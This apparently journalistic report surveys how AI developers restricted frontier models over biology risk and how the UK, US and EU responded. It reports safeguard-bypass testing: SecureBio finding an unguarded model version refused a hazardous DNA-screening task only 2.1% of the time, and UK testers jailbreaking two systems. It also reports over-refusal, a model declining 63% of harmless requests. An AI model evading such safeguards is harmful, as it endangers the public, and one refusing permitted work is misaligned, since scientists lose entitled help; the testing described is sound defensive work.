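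Anthropic applied these protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4. It had released every earlier Claude model under the weaker Level 2 protections, and the announcement didn't extend the new ones to any of them, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had outscored most of the virologists. Anthropic planned to keep testing Claude Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

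### OpenAI: from o3 to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released o3, the highest-scoring model in the first virology results, with biology safeguards already in place. It told Chow that its testers had spent a thousand hours trying to get dangerous help from its new models, and that its systems had flagged and blocked 98.7% of the unsafe biology conversations.

A 98.7% block rate is high, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 48% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can suspend an account long before the fiftieth. Still, the risk from repeated attempts helps explain why OpenAI told Axios that its safeguards needed something like "near perfection", and that human reviewers had to catch whatever the automated systems missed (*OpenAI warns models with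 higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warned that upcoming models would reach "High" capability under the company's policy. A model at that level could give meaningful help that enables novices with basic relevant training to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident that safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

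The post says OpenAI trains its models to give the public general explanations of sensitive biology without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI also classed detailed help with failed experiments as risky if given to people who might misuse it. The VCT measures this kind of help, but the post doesn't mention the test and refers mainly to OpenAI's own assessments and the experts it consulted.

OpenAI also ran monitors on all products that used its frontier models, with human review when needed. To look for weaknesses, it paired biologists with people skilled at breaking safeguards, since few people can do both jobs. It kept some details secret to avoid helping attackers.

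OpenAI had already put early versions of these safeguards on "many current models, like o3", and it used the experience to improve the safeguards. It still rated those models below High, and it presented the early safeguards as part of a plan for future models, not as a correction to an earlier assessment.

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places it in the same family as o3. OpenAI treated the agent as High and switched on the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI calling it the first model that the company had classified as High.

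The decision is hard to reconcile with o3's lower rating. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, notes that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. If the agent's results justified a precaution, o3's similar results would seem to justify one too.

OpenAI could reply that the agent's tools made it more useful over a long project than its test answers suggested, or that o3 already had some of the safeguards, so a new label might have changed little in practice. Neither reply shows that o3 was clearly below the threshold. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

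### Google: an early warning, later lifted

Google declined to comment to TIME on the virology results. It took the equivalent step on 1 August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several possible answers in parallel before replying.

Google's policy sets "critical capability levels" and, below each one, an alert threshold that warns when a model is getting close. In August, a model reached the relevant level if it could significantly assist a poorly resourced attacker, making them substantially more able to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold, and that Google needed more study to decide whether it had reached the level itself.

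Google released the model with added safeguards in the model and the surrounding system. It monitored use, closed or limited abusive accounts, and had testers try to break the protections. The company relied on an internal safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also judged that its protection of the model weights already met the standard its policy required for this level.

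Three months later, Google reversed its provisional judgement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that further analysis confirmed that Deep Think, by then in public use, had not reached the critical level. This downward revision is the clearest case of a developer changing its risk judgement on a released model.

Google had also changed the policy in between. In the September 2025 version, the critical level requires help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on both what the model can do and how likely people are to attempt an attack, so the same answers could count as less dangerous under the new definition. The report doesn't make clear which definition Google used to clear Deep Think.

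Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold that Deep Think had crossed, even though the newer model did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench and showed no significant change on the virology test. Because of the new definition, the lower rating does not necessarily mean that Gemini 3 Pro knew less about dangerous biology. Google still kept safeguards on the model.

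Google DeepMind gives benchmark scores less weight than the other companies do. It regards the knowledge measured by multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. It relied more on experts who compared the model's answers with what they could find on the web. The experts found that the model saved time but gave too little detail for a poorly resourced attacker to complete the work.

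Google also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The design closely resembles that of the trial by Hong and colleagues, so the two may be the same study and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

This approach is reasonable for novices, who gained little in the laboratory, but it is less reassuring when users have training. Google's outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users, while less trained users got minimal and sometimes negative value from it. A skilled biologist with little money would still count as a poorly resourced attacker under Google's definition.

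### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

By 2026, outside testers' findings could lead a developer to change a model's safeguards before its public release. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

SecureBio tested the same model in several configurations. One had all the safeguards that customers would encounter, another had the biology classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" one had neither classifiers nor trained refusals. Comparing them shows how much protection comes from the classifiers and how much from the trained refusals.

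The most important finding came from a hazardous agent task involving the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused it every time, even without classifiers, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused only 2.1% of the time. In some runs, it replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and continued, but SecureBio warned that the help it gave could still apply to a dangerous input.

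After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused the task every time, even without classifiers. In the versions with full safeguards, classifiers had blocked the task throughout, so an ordinary customer would have been refused both before and after the update.

The correction was still worthwhile because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI might switch them off for approved scientists. The railfree version scored about 70% on the task, so the model could give real help if nothing stopped it. But SecureBio checked the correction with the same benchmark that had revealed the fault, so a perfect result there is weaker evidence about other kinds of hazardous requests.

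Earlier SecureBio assessments had similar limits. The safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the task outright. When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5, it did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra went beyond questions about failed experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the new tests. In one, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, by Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, choosing the methods and recovering from mistakes without further guidance.

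OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safety guardrails would produce ideas for new threats in response to simple, open-ended requests. They judged the model weak at this. The result is reassuring about one danger, but OpenAI kept the details secret for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot check the experts' judgment. The company had not yet decided what result on the simulated laboratory work would be worrying.

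### BioTIER and changes after release

A test before release shows how the safeguards work at launch, but a company can change its classifiers at any time. SecureBio therefore built BioTIER, a set of 542 requests written by PhD-level biologists, to measure what models refuse. Since 6 October 2026, SecureBio has regularly repeated the test on released models from ten developers.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes three groups of requests. The most dangerous topics should be off limits to nearly everyone. Risky but legitimate research topics should be open only to verified scientists. Harmless biology, including topics close to the boundary, should be available to all. Each model gets one score for refusing requests in the first two groups and another for answering those in the third, because a model could do well on the first by refusing everything.

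| Model | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rose from 46% to 74% | Roughly steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Steady at about 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% | Steady at 97–99% |

The first row comes from earlier reruns that SecureBio did while preparing its paper on BioTIER. Google DeepMind introduced the tested model in February 2026 (*Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026). All refusals in the first run were soft refusals by the model, while almost all of those in the later run came from blocks in the surrounding system. SecureBio took this as a sign of a new or stricter layer of safeguards.

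Grok 4.7's refusal rate, by contrast, fell by about eight percentage points, and the share of hazardous requests that got past its safeguards rose from 11.5% to about 20%. Someone who relied on the October figure in November would have underestimated this share by nearly half.

Claude Opus 5.5 became more useful without becoming noticeably less strict. It failed to answer about 63% of the harmless requests at the end of October and 43% a week later. In a model card for newer models, Anthropic explained that it had been working to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. This change and the one in Grok 4.7 both came from the systems around the models, so a company can substantially change how its product behaves without releasing a new model.

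These scores measure whether a model refuses ordinary requests, and a jailbreak could produce different results. BioTIER's prompts also reflect SecureBio's view of what the public should be allowed to ask. A company that disagrees could score lower without having made a mistake.

xAI prefers a different test, for instance. In an announcement about its biology safeguards, xAI pointed out that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both halves of a LatchBio test, which covers refusing disguised hazards and completing routine research.

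### What happened to older models

The table sets the steps for new models beside those for models already in use.

| Company | New models in 2025 | Models already in use | Tests behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Filters on all Grok 4 products | Disputed: safeguards added after the virology test, or only promised for later versions | Mainly outside benchmarks |
| Anthropic | ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Earlier models came out under Level 2, and the announcement changed none of them | Its own trial and experts, plus outside benchmarks |
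| OpenAI | High rating for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning version | Early safeguards on models such as o3, still rated below High | Mainly its own assessments |
| Google | Extra safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Deep Think later cleared | Expert judgement, outside testers and benchmarks |

If the Center for AI Safety's account is correct, xAI is the best example of a company that restricted a released model because of an outside test. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best-documented case of a released model becoming stricter. However, SecureBio inferred that change from the model's behaviour, and no evidence links it to a particular test.

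Safeguards on a new model protect less if people can switch to an older model with weaker ones. Suppose a new model can solve 50 of 100 laboratory problems and its predecessor can solve 35 of the same 50. If the company puts strong classifiers on the new model but keeps selling the old one with weak classifiers, a determined user loses help with only 15 problems. The new model's classifiers protect much more once the company retires the old model or gives it the same safeguards.

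Part of the explanation may be how companies decide when to test again. Google DeepMind reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This rule doesn't require a reassessment when someone develops a better test but the model hasn't changed, as was the case with the VCT.

Companies may also regard older models as safer. Anthropic's Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*. This makes sense if the older model is less capable and has good safeguards of its own. The older model's assessment also has to stay up to date, since that model now handles the riskiest subjects.

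### Acting before there is proof

All four companies acted without showing that their models had enabled anyone to make a weapon, and two of them said so explicitly. Critics can reasonably ask why scientists should put up with refusals over a danger that nobody has demonstrated. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology, although he thinks they are unprepared for it.

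In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to answer 63% of harmless biology requests, which made it a poor assistant for most biologists. A scientist who can't get an answer about a routine experiment may switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

The companies reply that waiting for proof of harm would mean acting too late. OpenAI rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Fortune (2025) quoted one of its researchers as saying it would be "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without safeguards, even though he couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm. *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence.

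Complete proof may also be impossible to get safely. Steph Guerra of RAND told The Irish Times that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a biological weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that software can quickly reveal a jump in hacking ability, while confirming a jump in biology would take slow and costly laboratory experiments.

It is unreasonable to demand complete proof from companies, but they should still gather the evidence they can. Researchers can safely run trials with harmless organisms, as Hong and colleagues did, and OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was investing in such studies. A precaution is easier to defend when the company states what result would lead it to relax or tighten the safeguards. Anthropic said it might loosen the protections on Claude Opus 4, and Google lowered its rating of Deep Think. No company committed as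 clearly to raising an older model's rating if a better test showed that the model was more capable than previously thought.

The change in Claude Opus 5.5 also weakens the claim that safety and usefulness directly conflict. Much of the earlier loss of usefulness came from imprecise classifiers, and Anthropic could reduce it without giving up the precaution.

Giving approved scientists access could further reduce how much safeguards hinder legitimate research. In 2025, Hendrycks proposed that companies give unfiltered models to trusted researchers but not to new account holders. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run such programmes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested building on the checks that drug companies already use for staff who handle dangerous material. Scientists at small or poorly funded institutions could still find it hard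 to qualify.

A stronger criticism concerns the safeguards. The 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* points out that once a company admits its model may be dangerous, its case for release depends on the safeguards. According to the post, OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, but neither made a complete argument. The post also reports that Google provided almost no information and xAI said little more than that it had filters.

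That gap is easier to close than the gap in evidence about attacks. Outsiders can test safeguards without making anything dangerous, and SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows they can find faults in time for a company to fix them. But these companies chose to allow such tests. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Chow that the most conscientious companies spend time and money on this work while others don't have to. He wanted governments to require an evaluation before every release.

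## How governments responded

Inglesby proposed a compulsory evaluation before every release, and the European Union has come closest to requiring one. Britain tests many models but cannot make developers act on the results. In the United States, the firmest new federal rule applies to purchases of synthetic DNA. Only some of these measures drew on the biology tests, while others came after the virology results but had older causes.

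### What Britain's own tests found

The British government knew more than most governments about what models could do in biology because its AI Security Institute ran the tests itself. The institute's December 2025 trends report draws on two years of work and tests of more than 30 models.

Specialists scored 44% on the UK AI Security Institute's written questions about failed biology experiments, and the best models scored roughly 83%, almost 90% higher in relative terms. The institute uses its own questions and asks for open-ended answers, so this result doesn't depend on SecureBio's question-writing or its all-or-nothing marking. However, language models grade the answers, and the institute says that checking the graders' quality is still a significant part of its work.

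Another test paired photographs, such as one of a dish of bacterial colonies, with questions a novice might ask about them. Until shortly before the report, the models' answers had been far worse than the advice of a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory. In mid-2025, models beat the specialists for the first time, on tasks where the specialists scored 42%, 48% and 64%. The novice-style questions partly address the complaint that only an expert could ask the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, although the testers still chose the photographs.

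The institute also had models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. It marks them out of 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. Models did worse at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to finish a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

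In a comparison of non-experts, those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of people could write such a protocol with only the internet, about 54% could with a model (interval 41% to 66%). The effect is big, and close to the fourfold increase in odds that Zhang and colleagues later found in their computer exercises.

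The institute provides much less evidence about practical work. It says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates for these studies and no figure for people without a model. Some novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues succeeded with the internet alone, so success with a model doesn't show that the model caused it. Heavier users may also have succeeded more often because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments.

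The institute aimed to describe trends rather than compare particular models or developers. That is a sensible way to warn ministers, but readers can't tell which released product outperformed the specialists at which task, so no company had to explain a particular score.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit organisation backed by up to £300 million.

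Only £100 million of that is government money. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will join as research partners.

The UK's £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab is part of a £165 million initiative. The other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The AI Security Institute will get another £120 million, according to Reid's Bloomberg article *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026), which prints pounds as euros. That £120 million may matter more than the lab to anyone concerned about models already in use, because the institute is the body that tests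 them.

The Cabinet Office justifies the lab by saying that capable AI systems could lower barriers to harmful activity, but it doesn't cite a capability test. The lab also continues an older policy, the 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which aims to make the country resilient to biological risks by 2030, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*. The institute's results may well have helped persuade ministers to pay for the lab, but the published reasons don't establish this.

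Early detection and vaccines help against any outbreak, but neither restricts the information users can get from a model. The public project also depends on credits from two companies whose products contribute to the problem. This need not distort vaccine research, but the conflict would be more serious if the lab began judging how dangerous those companies' models were, which is not part of its announced role.

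### What the American plan asked for

In a short passage on biosecurity, the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommends requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check both the order and the customer. It recommends enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises. It also recommends that suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

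The plan's remaining biosecurity recommendation is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones, and to keep those evaluations up to date. CAISI is the renamed American AI safety institute that had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The plan didn't give CAISI power to stop a release or to order a company to reassess an older model.

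The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from August 2025, recommends designing evaluations of biological risk by first identifying the outcomes that would do most harm, then working out which model capabilities could lead to them, and only then writing tests. Developers already run many complicated evaluations, and the centre warns that copying this approach would be costly and could draw attention to lesser risks. On that advice, another test of everyday laboratory knowledge would be a poor use of CAISI's time unless it could be linked to an epidemic.

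Steph Guerra says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she built up the government's capacity to test models for national security weaknesses while at NIST. She has since left government and now works at RAND.

Research on AI capabilities has reached Congress more directly. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff wrote to the White House science office about AI and the trade in synthetic DNA (Ossoff, 2026). He cited recent studies and quoted an open letter, signed by AI executives, which warned that lack of knowledge might become a much weaker barrier to bad actors seeking biological weapons. He asked the executive branch for attention, but his letter wasn't binding.

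### The new rule on DNA orders

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a binding national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Screening means comparing an order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

The idea of screening DNA synthesis orders is much older than the biology tests. Scientists built a virus from chemically made DNA in 2002, and private groups developed screening software in the middle of that decade, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). An April 2024 White House framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, first made the use of suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal life sciences funding. SecureBio published the virology test a year later.

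In May 2025, a presidential order on the safety of biological research directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The order came only about two weeks after the virology results, so they are unlikely to have caused it. The replacement arrived 15 months late. Fear of AI may have helped revive the effort and influenced its timing, since The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August 2026 that the administration was rebuilding biosecurity work it had earlier cut. However, the policy's basic design predates the test scores.

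Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what those suppliers have to do:

- screen orders with software that NIST has verified
- verify customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

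NIST will also test suppliers and screening software with realistic challenges. Previously, the government relied mostly on companies' own statements. Researchers who commit a violation can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. A violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their laboratories.

The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that the policy's preamble acknowledges that careful firms have had to compete with firms that skip the checks. Inglesby made almost the same complaint about AI developers.

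Scientists gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought it would make misuse harder but found some of the wording too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only inside the United States and that screening is one tool among many, and she wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

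Endy doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time, and under the policy the agency's duties depend on available funding. NIST would have to set up DNA screening while its centre, CAISI, keeps up with new AI models, and if it is short of money it could do both badly.

Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the requirement to the whole market. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill, introduced on 31 August 2026, as still in committee. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. It wants the merged bill to cover every supplier and the Commerce Department to issue binding standards within a year. It also wants NIST to test screening software against sequences designed by AI, a request that concerns specialised design tools more than the troubleshooting advice that SecureBio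 measured.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum behind screening to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. She expects American rules to spread abroad because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel initiatives.

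### When new evidence concerns a model already on sale

None of the American measures on DNA specifies what a developer should do if a new test shows that a released model is more capable than its release assessment suggested. Europe has addressed this most clearly.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply. Its safety chapter lists chemical and biological weapons among the risks developers must always assess.

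Under the code, a developer explains in a report to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include changes to the model, serious incidents and material improvements in evaluation methods. A better test can therefore trigger a reassessment even if the model hasn't changed. If the developer then finds the risk unacceptable, it must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

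This was missing when SecureBio found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already on sale, outscored most virologists. A result like that would be a strong reason to update a report under the code, but the developer could still cite the modest results of laboratory trials and conclude that the risk is acceptable.

The developer makes the first judgement about whether new evidence is serious enough to trigger this duty, so it could dismiss an unfavourable test result. The code is also voluntary, although the Act behind it is legally binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, which is longer than it gives them for newer models. The older group includes o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

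California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger.

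A new benchmark score isn't an incident under that law, which mostly covers harm, stolen model weights and loss of control. The law requires a company to act on a result like SecureBio's only if the company has promised in its own framework to reassess older models when better tests appear. Breaking that promise can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion resembles the internet-only baseline in uplift trials. It is unclear how the law treats troubleshooting advice that a model puts together from public sources.

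New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. Faster reporting is useful after something has gone wrong, but it does little about a model that scored well on a new test and has caused no known harm.

| Measure | What it controls | Effect of new evidence about a released model | Legal force in November 2026 |
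|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing directly; it tests models | The institute can test the model again | No binding duty on developers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Can require a reassessment and an updated report | The Act is binding; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Nothing automatic, unless the developer's own framework requires it | Binding |
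| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Incident reports, but no duty triggered by a test score alone | Begins in January 2027 |
| US policy on DNA orders | Purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding | None | Issued, with full force in October 2027 |

### Controls on models and controls on materials

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives some support to both kinds of control. It says several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. It also says it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the physical work still hinders people. Governments could choose between the two approaches with more confidence if they knew this.

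The case for controlling materials starts from the fact that advice alone can't infect anyone. Some projects will still require an order for DNA, whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Checking that order works the same way however good the model was, and even if its safeguards failed.

People who often disagree about regulation supported this argument. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories of the open letter that Ossoff quoted, who include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and the leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA manufacturers' support is more persuasive than that of the AI executives, who had an obvious interest in a rule that puts the burden on another industry. However,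 manufacturers that already screen carefully would gain if their competitors had to pay for the same checks.

If it works well, screening DNA orders and customers also seems less likely than a chatbot's refusals to obstruct ordinary science. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and with little trouble.

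Screening would be an incomplete defence even if Sentinel Bio reached those goals. Up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen, and someone with bad intentions would have reason to choose one of them. The Belfer Center also lists weak suppliers among the vulnerabilities. Screening can't catch a project that never involves a suspicious order, or prevent someone who already has the material from getting advice.

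Controls on models can act at those other points. A developer can refuse to help with planning or a failed experiment, even for a trained biologist, and may notice a worrying pattern in an account long before the user buys anything.

These controls have become stronger where developers have worked on them. In 2024 and 2025, the UK institute tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts found a general way past the first in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. They also got past the second, but it took more than seven hours and a new method, which the institute thinks a novice would need far longer to develop. The institute also found that basic methods still worked on some other recent systems.

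A more lasting problem is that one company's safeguards don't apply to other companies' models. Based on outside data about general abilities, the institute estimated that the best models with published weights trail the best closed models by four to eight months. After that, people can download a comparable model and remove its refusals. The institute still sees value in the delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", because governments can use it to strengthen other defences.

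The lag between closed and downloadable models is a long enough buffer only if governments act within it. The American policy on DNA orders takes 340 days, or about 11 months, to come fully into force. If a closed model had gained a dangerous new ability on the day the White House issued the policy, and the lag still held, a downloadable model could have caught up three to seven months before the last requirements applied. A 15-month delay had already preceded the policy.

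This favours starting with rules on materials if a government has limited time, since those rules take longest to put in place and keep working after a model's weights are public. Model safeguards still matter in the meantime, because a developer can tighten its classifiers within days of a worrying test, and these may be the only new obstacle some people face until DNA screening covers private buyers as well as federal grantees.
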